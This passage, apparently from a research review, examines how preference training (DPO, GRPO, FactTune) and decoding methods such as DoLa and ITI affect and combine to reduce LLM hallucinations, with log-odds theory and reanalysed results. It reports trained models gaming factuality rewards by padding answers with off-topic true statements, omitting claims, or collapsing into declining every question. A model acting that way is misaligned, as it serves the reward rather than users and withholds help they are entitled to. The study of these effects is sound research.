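Raters often favour answers that sound confident and give plenty of detail. A rater may prefer a fluent sentence naming Sydney as Australia's capital to the bare word "Canberra", and DPO then makes Sydney more probable. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), who give this example in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, ran standard DPO on seven instruction-tuned models and had GPT-4o-mini grade the answers. The hallucination rate fell on two models and rose on five, including Qwen2-7B, where it went from 18.2% to 23.8%. However, their training data included synthetic errors and a rebalanced mix of pairs, so the effect of natural preference data could be smaller.

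Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, observed the effect of longer answers in Llama-2-70B. They fine-tuned the model on 3,200 human-written answers, then ran DPO on pairs that the model had ranked by how well they followed the instruction. The DPO model's answers beat the SFT model's in 72.9% of comparisons. Its biographies were 22% longer and contained 24.6 correct facts instead of 21.1, but errors rose faster, from 26.8 to 35.0, and precision fell from 44.7% to 42.3%. On a set of everyday factual instructions, however, precision rose by three points.

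A language model's grades for overall quality make a poor reward for improving factuality. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on such grades, and the share of false claims in its long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting the factual error in an answer raised its grade by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

Training on true statements can also increase errors if the model does not know the facts in them. Lin and colleagues tested this in a pilot study by training Llama-2-7B to write biographies, with 500 people as subjects for training and 183 for testing. They generated the training biographies either from the model's own knowledge or with retrieved passages in the prompt. The trained models had no retrieved passages at test time.

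| Llama-2-7B | Precision | Correct facts | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, own knowledge | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Untrained, with retrieved passages | 55.4% | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with retrieval | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, its own best over its own worst | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, retrieval biographies over its own | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

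The biographies written with retrieval were by far the most accurate training text, but training on them produced the less factual model under both SFT and DPO. Lin and colleagues attribute this to details in the biographies that the model had never stored. A model trained to write such details has to invent them when it no longer has the retrieved passages.

The SFT result is weak evidence by itself, because the gap is only 2.2 points over 183 biographies. The DPO gap of 18 points is far too large to be noise, but it may have another cause. Every preferred biography came from one source and every rejected one from the other, so the model could lower the DPO loss by learning any difference between the sources, such as how specific the text is.

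Two later experiments support the pilot's result. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on preferred answers that the model had written with access to a reference document. The share of correct sentences fell from 49.2% to 39.4%. A version trained on pairs of its own unaided answers reached 77.5% and wrote a third as many sentences. Training on pairs sampled from a different model, InternLM2-7B, gave 59.4%, so unfamiliar text is not always harmful, but it helped less than the model's own.

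In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same Llama model on correct answers to questions from CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, including answers the model did not know. Wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 71.1%, partly because the model stopped saying that it did not know, but correct answers also fell, from 40.1% to 28.9%.

### Repairing the pairs

FLAME keeps unfamiliar facts out of the training data. The model first classifies each instruction by whether it calls for a factual answer. For those that do, SFT uses answers sampled from the pre-trained model instead of human-written ones, and DPO adds pairs ranked by factual precision to the usual ones. On Llama-2-70B, biography precision was 47.9%, compared with 42.3% after standard SFT and DPO. Correct facts rose slightly, from 24.6 to 25.9, errors fell from 35.0 to 28.5, and the two models' answers were about equally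 helpful. The pre-trained model, prompted with five example biographies, was still more precise at 53.1%, but it gave only 15.3 correct facts.

Gu and colleagues' Mask-DPO addresses a different flaw. In the Yo-Yo Ma example, DPO lowers the probability of everything in biography A, including the true claim that he plays the cello. It also raises the probability of any error in the preferred answer. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its sentences, so Mask-DPO can leave some sentences out of the loss. It keeps only the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one.

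On held-out questions, plain DPO raised the share of correct sentences from 49.2% to 68.4%, and Mask-DPO raised it to 77.5%. However, the checker used to score these answers had also labelled the training data. When Gu and colleagues rescored the same answers with FActScore, the improvement was far smaller, from 19.4% before training to 23.4% with plain DPO and 25.6% with Mask-DPO. On biographies, which were not in the training data, Mask-DPO raised precision from 30.3% to 39.4%. Errors per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but correct facts also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2.

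Chaduvula and colleagues' method, F-DPO, labels each answer as factual or hallucinated and makes two changes. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, it swaps them. It also alters the loss to

L = −log σ( β (m − λ Δh) )

where m is the difference between the two logarithms in the DPO loss, and Δh is 1 if only the preferred answer is factual and 0 otherwise. With their λ of 100, the factual answer must gain 100 on the hallucinated one before the loss even falls to 0.69, where plain DPO begins. Training therefore keeps pushing on these pairs long after plain DPO would have eased off, which might worsen the overconfidence that preference training can cause.

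F-DPO cut Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate from 42.4% to 8.4%, but raised Gemma-2-2B's from 9.8% to 11.6%. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training answers and graded the results, so some of the improvement may reflect that model's judgements. On TruthfulQA, which does not depend on the grader, F-DPO raised the MC1 score of Qwen2.5-14B from 50.0% to 58.5%, while standard DPO lowered it to 47.2%.

### Online reinforcement learning and its guards against short answers

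DPO usually works offline, from pairs collected once before training. Online reinforcement learning samples fresh answers from the model as it changes. Most recent factuality work uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model writes a group of answers to each prompt. The advantage of answer i compares its reward with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

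Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative advantage. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen and colleagues used this method to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason in writing before it answers. Existing reasoning models gave them cause to try, because these make more errors than their ordinary counterparts. DeepSeek-R1's precision over six test sets was 44.7%, for example, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3. Their reward for an answer with F supported claims out of T is

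F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ · [1 if a judge prefers it to the starting model's answer, otherwise 0]

The λ term rewards detail, and the μ term rewards relevance. The researchers dropped the division by the standard deviation and cut the checker's time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds to keep pace with training. Before applying either DPO or GRPO, they used SFT to train the model on its most precise answers.

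| Training after SFT | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (no training) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| GRPO, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| GRPO, precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| GRPO, precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The most precise version also made the largest number of supported claims, yet a GPT-4o judge usually preferred the untrained model's answers. The trained model padded its answers with true but general statements. In an early run, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model identified him as an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law. Reporting the number of supported claims alongside precision reveals answers that are too short, but not answers that drift off the subject.

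DPO and the final GRPO model are almost equally precise but differ in helpfulness, and most of that difference appears only when the relevance term is added to the reward. For DPO, Chen and colleagues guarded against short answers by using only preference pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 10%.

In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) guard against omissions by checking each answer against a list of points that a good answer to the question should cover. When they rewarded Qwen3-4B only for answers with no unsupported sentences, the share of such answers rose from 21.4% to 41.2%, but checklist coverage fell from 45.9% to 33.4% and claims per answer fell from 16.0 to 11.7. A reward that combined support, coverage and relevance raised coverage to 49.9% and claims per answer to 24.9, but it raised the share of fully supported answers only to 27.3%, about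 30% of the gain from the first reward.

The KL penalty itself discourages very short answers, because they are improbable under the original model. Some developers omit it. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version of GRPO that uses a penalty for information density instead.

### Changing the answer, its length or the decision to answer

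A lower hallucination rate can mean that the model gives different answers, makes fewer claims or declines more questions. Chen, Asai and colleagues measured these effects separately. Their reward is 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the whole answer and retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise, so "I don't know" scores 1. Training Qwen3-8B with this reward cut false claims in long answers from 61.9% to 37.5% and wrong answers to short questions from 60.6% to 27.6%.

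Almost all of the improvement came from omitting claims. The number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so unsupported claims fell from about 21 to 5. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the time. When the researchers told it to guess anyway, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training. Training had taught the model which answers to withhold but left its knowledge unchanged. The result also depended on the strength of the KL penalty, β. Setting β to 0.001 led to brief, uninformative answers, and raising it to 0.003 prevented them.

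Wei and colleagues' TruthRL trains a model directly on when to decline. It rewards a correct answer with +1, an admission of uncertainty with 0 and a wrong answer with −1. A reward that only separates correct from not correct gives declining the same score as a wrong answer, so guessing never scores worse than declining. On CRAG, the three-valued reward cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's wrong answers from 44.5% to 16.3%. Correct answers fell from 40.1% to 38.7%, and the share of declined questions rose from about 15% to 45%.

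In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that this reward can drive a model to decline everything. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and refusals, and the refusals in those groups have the positive advantage. Once the model always declines, all the rewards in a group are equal and learning stops. KARL rewards a refusal only if no answer in the group was correct, and penalises it otherwise. It also trains in two stages. In the first, it rewards only correct answers on part of the data, so that the model keeps trying to answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 16.7%, while correct answers rose from 38.7% to 42.7%.

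Gao and colleagues' comparison runs show that training can also change which answer a model gives. When the same model was trained with a reward for correct answers only, its accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 38.7% to 56.3%. Some of that gain may have come from learning the expected style of answer, since the model had trained on other questions from that dataset. But its accuracy also rose from 55.8% to 66.0% on biomedical questions from BioASQ, which it had not trained on. The original model declined to answer only 0.3% of the BioASQ questions, so attempting more questions cannot explain the ten-point gain.

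## What theory predicts when both are applied

Take a question with one right answer and one wrong one. Training and decoding both change the gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers, the log-odds:

L = log( p_right / p_wrong )

The right answer has probability σ(L), where σ is the sigmoid function, so the answers are equally probable at L = 0. The theory of how the methods combine is fairly simple on this scale.

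### When the two terms add

At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, which *EXACT* (2026) derives step by step, preference training has added each answer's reward divided by β to its log-probability under the reference model:

log π(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y) / β + constant

The constant is the same for every answer, so it cancels when the wrong answer's log-probability is subtracted from the right one's. If L₀ is the log-odds before training, the log-odds afterwards are

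L₀ + t, where t = (r_right − r_wrong) / β

A decoding-time method adds a further term to the log-odds, d on the untrained model and d′ on the trained one. With both methods, the log-odds are L₀ + t + d′. The gains therefore add in log-odds exactly when d′ = d, that is, when training doesn't change what the decoding method contributes.

This formula treats an answer as a single unit, but a model chooses one token at a time. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) gives the corresponding result for tokens. The optimal model multiplies the reference model's probability for each token by the exponential of the weighted expected future reward after choosing that token. The argument therefore also holds for a single token, with expected future reward in place of r.

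It fails if either answer has a probability of exactly zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that KL-penalised training cannot give any probability to an answer that had none under the reference model. A softmax never produces an exact zero, but DoLa's plausibility cut-off does. Suppose the right token has a probability of 5% and the wrong one 90%. DoLa removes the right token because it has less than a tenth of the wrong token's probability. If training adds 1.5 to the log-odds, the right token rises to about a quarter of the wrong token's probability, and DoLa can then choose a token it would have removed without the training.

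### Why accuracy does not add

Suppose the log-odds of the right answer start at −0.5, and that training adds 1.5 and decoding adds 1.0, whether they are used alone or together. Under sampling, the probability of the right answer rises from 37.8% to 73.1% with training alone, to 62.2% with decoding alone and to 88.1% with both. If the two gains added in percentage points, using both would give 97.6%. The interaction is therefore −9.5 points, because the sigmoid, which converts log-odds to probability, flattens as it approaches 1.

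A harder question, with log-odds of −2.0, gives the opposite result:

| Probability of the right answer | Start at −0.5 | Start at −2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 37.8% | 11.9% | 24.8% |
| Decoding only | 62.2% | 26.9% | 44.6% |
| Training only | 73.1% | 37.8% | 55.4% |
| Both | 88.1% | 62.2% | 75.2% |
| Interaction (points) | −9.5 | +9.5 | 0 |

Here the first method moves the question towards the steep middle of the sigmoid, where the same shift has a larger effect. For positive t and d, the interaction is zero when L₀ = −(t + d)/2 and positive below that point. In this example that point is −1.25, which corresponds to a 22% chance of answering correctly. On a benchmark with equal numbers of the two questions, the gains would appear to add perfectly, even though they don't on either question alone.

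Greedy decoding makes the effect sharper, since the answer depends only on the sign of the log-odds L. If L starts at −0.5, either method alone corrects the answer, and adding the second doesn't change it. If L starts at −2.0, neither method alone is enough, but together they raise L to +0.5 and correct the answer.

Over a whole benchmark, the decoding method alone corrects the questions that start with log-odds between −1.0 and 0. The trained model already answers every question that started above −1.5 correctly, so adding the decoding method to it corrects those that started between −2.5 and −1.5. The interaction is the share of questions in this lower band minus the share in the upper one. If 15% of questions start in the upper band and 6% in the lower, the decoding method gains 15 points on the untrained model and 6 on the trained one. The interaction is then −9 points, even though the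 two methods' effects add exactly in log-odds.

A shortfall in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that two methods do the same thing. The benchmark may just have many near misses, which either method can correct. These calculations use the same t and d for every question, but real methods will help more on some questions than on others.

### How far log-odds addition holds in real models

The closest empirical test combines steering, the general name for shifting a model's activations during generation, with examples in the prompt. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements that fit a persona, such as a psychopathic or nihilistic one. They varied the number of example answers in the prompt, N, up to 128, and the strength, m, of a difference-of-means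 shift. Their formula for the log-odds of an answer that fits the persona is

a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

with four fitted constants, a, b, γ and α. The formula has no term that multiplies m by N, so steering and examples simply add. Its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. As the formula implies, behaviour could switch abruptly when a small change in either m or N took the log-odds past zero.

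This is good evidence that the effect of steering can add to that of another influence on the model, but the other influence was a prompt, not a change of weights. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to averages over many prompts, so it may not hold for individual questions. The effect of steering stopped being linear at large strengths, and steering had no clear effect on another model, phi-4-mini-instruct.

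In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured weight changes on the same scale. They tested steering vectors, updates to a single weight matrix and LoRA (low-rank adaptation, which trains a small addition to the weights) in instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They multiplied each learned change by a factor m and measured the log-odds of answers that expressed a target concept. All three methods produced similar curves. The log-odds rose roughly linearly for small m, then levelled off. The model's ability to produce a coherent, relevant answer peaked near m = 0 and declined on either side.

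Xu and colleagues attribute both effects to activations leaving their normal range, which strong ITI shifts can also cause. If they are right, a method that works well alone may push a trained model beyond the straight part of the curve, making d′ smaller than d. However, they tested personality traits, power-seeking and other concepts, and did not measure factual accuracy.

### Decoding that brings new information

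By Bayes' rule, independent pieces of evidence add in log-odds. A decoding-time method acts like independent evidence if it helps on questions where training did not, or helps for unrelated reasons. For example, a developer might train on preference pairs of biographies and take ITI directions from TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions.

Whether the accuracy gains add depends on whether the two methods help the same questions. In an example with two questions, both start at log-odds of −0.5. If training adds 1.5 to the first question only, and decoding adds 1.0 to the second only, each method corrects one answer under greedy decoding and together they correct two, so the accuracy gains add in full. If both methods instead raise the log-odds of the same question by these amounts, each corrects it alone and together they still correct only one.

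Fine-tuning and steering can have different effects because of how a language model is structured. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified layer that outputs x + W·F(x), where x is the input, F(x) is a set of features computed from it and W is a weight matrix. Fine-tuning W changes W·F(x) but not x. Steering after the layer acts on the whole sum, so it cannot adjust x and F(x) separately if they point in the same direction. Using both lets the model weight the two parts independently, and Adila and colleagues prove that it can then represent functions that neither change can produce alone.

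That proof shows what is possible, but a developer who applies both methods may not achieve it. Adila and colleagues' steering method is also more flexible than ITI because it trains a matrix whose effect depends on the input.

### Decoding that repeats what training learned

Suppose instead that the decoding method favours the same answers as training, in the same proportions. Its term is then a multiple of t, and adding it amounts to training more strongly. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, show this with a method called DeRa, which mixes the logits h of the models before and after training:

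h = λ · h_trained + (1 − λ) · h_ref

The mixture is the reference model at λ = 0 and the trained model at λ = 1. Above 1, it moves past the trained model in the same direction. The log-odds become L₀ + λt. Liu and colleagues prove that mixing over whole answers gives exactly the model that training with β/λ instead of β would have produced. DeRa approximates this by mixing token by token.

In the worked example, t was 1.5. A decoding method that adds 1.0 in the same direction brings the total to 2.5, which corresponds to λ = 5/3. If the developer trained with β = 0.1, training with β = 0.06 would have given the same 88.1% without any decoding method.

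The same equivalence also means that a decoding term can stand in for training. *Drift* (2025) describes a technique in which a developer trains only a small model. During decoding, the developer adds the difference between the small model's trained and untrained logits to the logits of a large model that has not had this training.

Whether strengthening the effect of training at decoding time helps depends on how strong the original training was. Liu and colleagues trained a summarising model with β = 0.1 and had a larger model, PaLM 2, judge its output on 1,000 texts. Values of λ above 1 improved the summaries, which means the original training had been too weak, and models retrained with the corresponding smaller β gave closely matching results. In another run the training had been too strong, and values below 1 were better.

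Liu and colleagues also give one example involving hallucination. They trained a version of PaLM 2 to rewrite lists of arguments without adding anything. At λ = 0.011, close to the reference model, it added a claim about low-income borrowers that was not in the list. At λ = 2 it kept to the arguments it was given, but at λ = 5 it copied them word for word and inserted meaningless text. This single example has no measured hallucination rate, but it is consistent with the decline Xu and colleagues found at high strength. Extra strength also amplifies mistakes from training. For example, if the reward favoured vague answers, a decoding term that repeats that reward will make them even vaguer.

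Weight updates and steering are likely to learn overlapping changes when trained on the same data. Adila and colleagues show that early in training, the largest changes in both follow the model's current errors, and in a Llama model the main directions the two methods learned were almost the same. They trained LoRA and steering together on nine combinations of model and task, covering mathematics, reading and common sense. Joint training beat the better of the two methods in only three. When they constrained steering to be orthogonal to the weight update, it did so in six. Part of that gain could have come from having more trainable parameters. Compared with a larger LoRA that had slightly more parameters than the combination, the orthogonal version won five, tied one and lost three.

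ITI and preference training usually learn from different data, so this result doesn't directly apply to them. But neither method has such a constraint, so both could find the same direction.

### A fixed shift is a change of weights

ITI can be written into the model because its shift never varies. An attention layer multiplies its heads' output a by a matrix Q and may add a constant vector b, the bias. If s is the shift, then

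Q(a + s) + b = Qa + (b + Qs)

The right-hand side is an ordinary layer with a new bias. Li and colleagues released a version of Llama-2-7B edited this way, so it needs no intervention while it runs. DoLa has no equivalent edited model because its adjustment changes with every token.

Training could therefore, in principle, have produced the same model as ITI, provided it was free to change the biases. If preference training has already moved the heads in the direction of truth, applying ITI pushes them further the same way. The label "decoding-time" describes how the developer found and applied the change, and does not guarantee that its effect differs from that of training.

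The equivalence is much weaker in the other direction. Xu and colleagues write both kinds of change in one formula, where h is a layer's input:

(W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

Steering changes only the bias b, so it shifts the activations by the same amount and in the same direction for every input. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights W, so the shift ΔW·h depends on the input, and training can move the activations one way for one question and the opposite way for another.

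Results from Adila and colleagues suggest how much performance steering loses when it can't vary with the input. On six reasoning and language tasks, steering that could vary came within 0.2 to 0.9 points of full fine-tuning on average. Steering with one constant vector per layer fell short by 1.7 to 4.7 points, depending on the model. Those constant vectors were trained on each task, whereas ITI takes its directions from simple averages, so ITI probably recovers less of fine-tuning's gain.

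In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) translate weight updates into steering vectors. They calculate how each activation would change if a LoRA update were applied very weakly, then average this change over many prompts to get a fixed vector. Averaging discards how the change depends on the input, and the error of the linear approximation grows with the strength of the update and the curvature of the model's response.

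The vectors were tested on three writing styles, such as answering in bullet points, alone and in combination. With vectors at a single layer, three models showed the requested style 46.4% of the time, compared with 30.3% for the best existing steering method. Merged weight updates reached 79.9%, but they covered every layer, so some of the gap may come from the number of layers rather than the translation.

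Mathematically, both Kunda and colleagues' translation and Adila and colleagues' equivalence are first-order results, meaning that they hold for small changes. Small changes also add. If training changes the weights by u and decoding shifts the activations by v, the combined effect on the log-odds is approximately

A·u + B·v + C·u·v

plus terms in u² and v², which each method would produce by itself. The interaction in log-odds is C·u·v, which becomes negligible when both changes are small. ITI moves each selected head by 15 standard deviations, so there is little reason to expect its interaction with training to be negligible. Theory alone does not give the sign or size of C. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, compare methods for adapting models and rate the evidence on whether steering combines well with other changes as mixed or too thin to judge.

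### Training that changes the layers DoLa compares

DoLa's term comes from the model's own layers, and training can change these. Let ℓ_N be the log-odds of the right answer at the last layer and ℓ_M the log-odds at the early layer. Chuang and colleagues' score subtracts the early log-probability from the last one, so under DoLa the log-odds are

ℓ_N − ℓ_M

Its contribution is d = −ℓ_M, which is positive if the early layer favours the wrong answer. If training adds t_N at the last layer and t_M at the early one, the log-odds under DoLa become

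(ℓ_N + t_N) − (ℓ_M + t_M)

After training, DoLa contributes d′ = −(ℓ_M + t_M), so the interaction in log-odds is exactly −t_M. This assumes DoLa selects the same early layer before and after training and that both answers pass the cut-off.

In the worked example the last layer starts at −0.5, DoLa adds 1.0 and training adds 1.5 at the last layer. Training alone gives 73.1%. The result with both methods depends on what training does to the early layer:

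| Change at the early layer (t_M) | DoLa's term after training | Right answer with both |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +1.5 | 92.4% |
| 0 | +1.0 | 88.1% |
| +0.5 | +0.5 | 81.8% |
| +1.0 | 0 | 73.1% |
| +1.5 | −0.5 | 62.2% |

If training changes only what happens after the early layer, the terms add in full. If it also makes the right answer more probable at the early layer, DoLa subtracts that improvement. In the last row, training improves the early layer as much as the final one, so the subtraction cancels the gain from training. DoLa then gives the right answer the same 62.2% probability as it did before training, which is lower than the trained model gives without DoLa.

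Training can change the log-odds read from the early layer even if it doesn't change the early layers themselves. DoLa uses the same vocabulary head to read both layers, so an update to the head changes both sets of log-odds. Training may also lead DoLa to select a different early layer. Once training has raised the last layer's log-odds above 2.3, the cut-off removes the wrong answer, so DoLa has no further effect.

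### What experiments should find

The three possibilities lead to different predictions:

| How decoding relates to training | Interaction in log-odds | Questions that each method corrects | Effect of stronger training |
|---|---|---|---|
| It brings new information | Near zero at moderate strength | Mostly different | Does not replace the decoding gain |
| It repeats what training learned | Near zero, then negative as the curve flattens | Mostly the same | Gives the same gain without the decoding method |
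| It compares layers that training changed | −t_M | Depends on the change at the early layer | Can shrink or reverse the decoding gain |

Four accuracy scores are not enough to tell whether the second method adds new information or repeats the first's. A question that starts at −2.0 needs a total increase of more than 2.0, which two methods can supply whether their information is the same or different. Accuracy can therefore show a positive interaction even when both methods carry the same information.

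A fifth run would help separate them. The experimenter would retrain with a smaller β, or approximate this with DeRa, to find the training strength that gives the best accuracy without a decoding method. If the decoding method still improves that model, it probably adds something that stronger training could not. If it doesn't, the earlier gain came from making up for training that was too weak.

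For DoLa, a more direct check is to measure the log-odds at the early layer before and after training, which gives t_M without generating any text. Testing the other predictions requires the log-odds for each question as well as a count of correct answers. Testers already compute the necessary probabilities for TruthfulQA's multiple-choice scores, so they only have to save them.

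## Experiments that apply both to the same model

Only one published experiment appears to run DoLa on the same models before and after factuality training. Tian and colleagues included it as a short extra test in their paper on FactTune, which trains a model with DPO on pairs of answers ranked by estimated factuality. Other experiments are similar but use instruction tuning or SFT instead of DPO.

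### DoLa on a factuality-tuned model

Tian and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-1 and Llama-2. They had each model write short biographies of 125 well-known people and answer one question about each of 100 medical conditions, all held out from training. An automatic checker based on FActScore counted the correct and incorrect claims in each answer. For medical answers, they also used GPT-3.5 to check whether each claim was relevant to the question, and only relevant claims could count as correct.

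The starting point was an SFT model, trained on all the sampled answers whether or not they were accurate. Tian and colleagues applied ITI and DoLa to this model as baselines for comparison with FactTune. They then ran DoLa on the model trained with FactTune-FS, the version that ranks answers by checking them against Wikipedia. These runs fill all four cells for each model and task:

| Precision | SFT | SFT + DoLa | FactTune | FactTune + DoLa | DoLa gain on SFT | DoLa gain on FactTune | Interaction |
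|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 69.6% | 73.7% | 81.2% | 83.1% | +4.1 | +1.9 | −2.2 |
| Llama-1, medical | 60.0% | 64.0% | 74.6% | 78.5% | +4.0 | +3.9 | −0.1 |
| Llama-2, biographies | 68.7% | 68.4% | 88.0% | 87.3% | −0.3 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Llama-2, medical | 62.7% | 62.7% | 80.9% | 83.0% | 0.0 | +2.1 | +2.1 |

Training had a much larger effect than DoLa, raising precision by 12 to 19 points. Adding DoLa improved the trained model further in three of the four cases, and Tian and colleagues conclude that DoLa "frequently composes with factuality fine-tuning". This requires only that the combination beat FactTune alone, which is a weaker claim than saying that the two gains add up in full.

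On average, DoLa gained nearly as much on the trained models (1.8 points) as on the SFT models (2.0), as expected if the two methods' gains add, but the results differed greatly between Llama-1 and Llama-2. On Llama-1, DoLa added about four points before training. After training, it kept that gain on medical questions and lost about half of it on biographies. On Llama-2, DoLa did not improve the SFT model, so training had no gain to reduce. This fits the finding by Da Silva and colleagues that DoLa's improvements are mostly insignificant outside the Llama-1 family. The Llama-2 results are therefore little evidence of whether the gains from two working methods overlap.

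The choice of scale matters for one row, Llama-1's medical answers. The gains there add almost exactly in percentage points, but the combination did slightly better than predicted in error ratios because DoLa removed 10% of the SFT model's errors and 15% of the trained model's.

### Correct and incorrect claims

A model can raise precision by making fewer claims, so each entry below gives the average number of correct claims per answer, followed by the average number of incorrect ones.

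| Correct / incorrect | SFT | SFT + DoLa | FactTune | FactTune + DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 13.5 / 6.5 | 12.4 / 4.7 | 14.5 / 3.7 | 14.8 / 3.3 |
| Llama-1, medical | 10.0 / 6.9 | 9.2 / 5.6 | 12.6 / 4.2 | 11.6 / 3.2 |
| Llama-2, biographies | 13.5 / 6.5 | 13.3 / 6.5 | 19.3 / 2.8 | 18.8 / 2.8 |
| Llama-2, medical | 10.7 / 6.2 | 9.9 / 6.1 | 13.3 / 3.0 | 13.1 / 2.7 |

FactTune increased the number of correct claims and reduced the number of errors in every row. DoLa reduced correct claims in all four rows when applied to the SFT model, and in three of the four when applied to the FactTune model. Adding DoLa to FactTune produced both more correct claims and fewer errors only for Llama-1's biographies.

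Llama-1's medical answers are the strongest evidence that the two methods' gains in precision add up, but the result looks less impressive when errors and correct claims are counted separately. DoLa removed one error and one correct claim from each of the trained model's answers. A developer worried about false medical advice might accept that trade, but part of the four-point gain in precision comes from shorter answers.

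DoLa also made the text less fluent. Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 100 samples from each method with the SFT model's text. GPT-4 rated the DoLa text more fluent 16% of the time, the FactTune-FS text 33% and the ITI text 57%.

### An earlier version with different results

The November 2023 preprint by Tian and colleagues contains the same experiment with smaller test sets of 59 people and 50 medical conditions. Its results are very different:

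| Precision, preprint | SFT | SFT + DoLa | FactTune | FactTune + DoLa | DoLa gain on SFT | DoLa gain on FactTune | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 56.8% | 75.4% | 81.2% | 86.4% | +18.6 | +5.2 | −13.4 |
| Llama-1, medical | 63.0% | 57.6% | 70.7% | 76.7% | −5.4 | +6.0 | +11.4 |
| Llama-2, biographies | 70.1% | 69.6% | 89.5% | 86.5% | −0.5 | −3.0 | −2.5 |
| Llama-2, medical | 63.5% | 69.0% | 78.3% | 79.4% | +5.5 | +1.1 | −4.4 |

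Both medical interactions change sign between the preprint and the published version. The preprint's results suggest that DoLa and FactTune overlap heavily on Llama-1's biographies and strongly reinforce each other on its medical answers. Both effects nearly disappear in the published version.

Most of the change on Llama-1's biographies comes from one cell, the SFT model's precision, which rose from 56.8% to 69.6%. The FactTune model's precision stayed at 81.2%. On the medical questions, the cell for DoLa alone changed most, from 57.6% to 64.0%. One unusual cell can therefore create or hide an interaction.

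Besides using larger test sets in the published version, Tian and colleagues added a validation set, trained on 288 people instead of 296, and changed the example prompt from "a short biography" to "a paragraph biography". We can't tell whether the results differ because of these changes or by chance, but either explanation weakens any general claim about whether the gains combine, because the result depends on details that should hardly matter.

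The conclusion that DoLa usually helps a FactTune model is more stable. In both versions, it holds for three of the four cases, and the exception is Llama-2's biographies.

DoLa's effect was just as inconsistent on Llama-2-Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF for general helpfulness. In the preprint, DoLa raised biography precision by 5.4 points and lowered medical precision by 5.4 points. The published version reports gains of 1.9 points on biographies and 0.5 points on medical questions. Tian and colleagues also applied FactTune to the chat model, reaching 82.1% on biographies and 66.7% on medical questions, but they did not apply DoLa to the fine-tuned model.

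### How much of this could be chance

Neither version gives error bars for these precision figures, but they can be estimated roughly by treating every claim as an independent observation. Each biography cell in the published version has about 2,100 to 2,800 claims, which gives a 95% interval of a little over ±3 points for the interaction. For the medical questions, the interval is a little over ±4 points. All four published interactions fall inside these ranges, so none is distinguishable from zero.

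This estimate is probably too optimistic. Errors cluster within answers, since a model that confuses two people will get many claims in the same biography wrong. As a check, the same formula applied to the preprint, with one question per medical condition, gives intervals of about ±5 and ±7 points for the two Llama-1 cases. The interactions of −13.4 and +11.4 would then both count as statistically significant, in opposite directions, yet neither reappeared.

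Some later papers on factuality training report how much results vary between training runs. Chaduvula and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with three random seeds and found hallucination rates of 41.3% ± 0.7 for standard DPO and 29.2% ± 0.4 for their own method. This 12-point difference is clearly larger than the variation between their runs. Detecting a two-point interaction between a training method and a decoding method would require repeated runs of all four conditions (neither method, each alone, and both together).

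The evidence for the gain from training is stronger because human raters also checked it. They rated 25 answers per model and task from Llama-1, and found that biographies were 58.2% accurate for the SFT model and 84.6% accurate for FactTune-FS. For medical answers, accuracy was 66.2% and 83.8%. Human raters did not check the combination with DoLa, so DoLa's style could have affected the automatic checker without anyone noticing.

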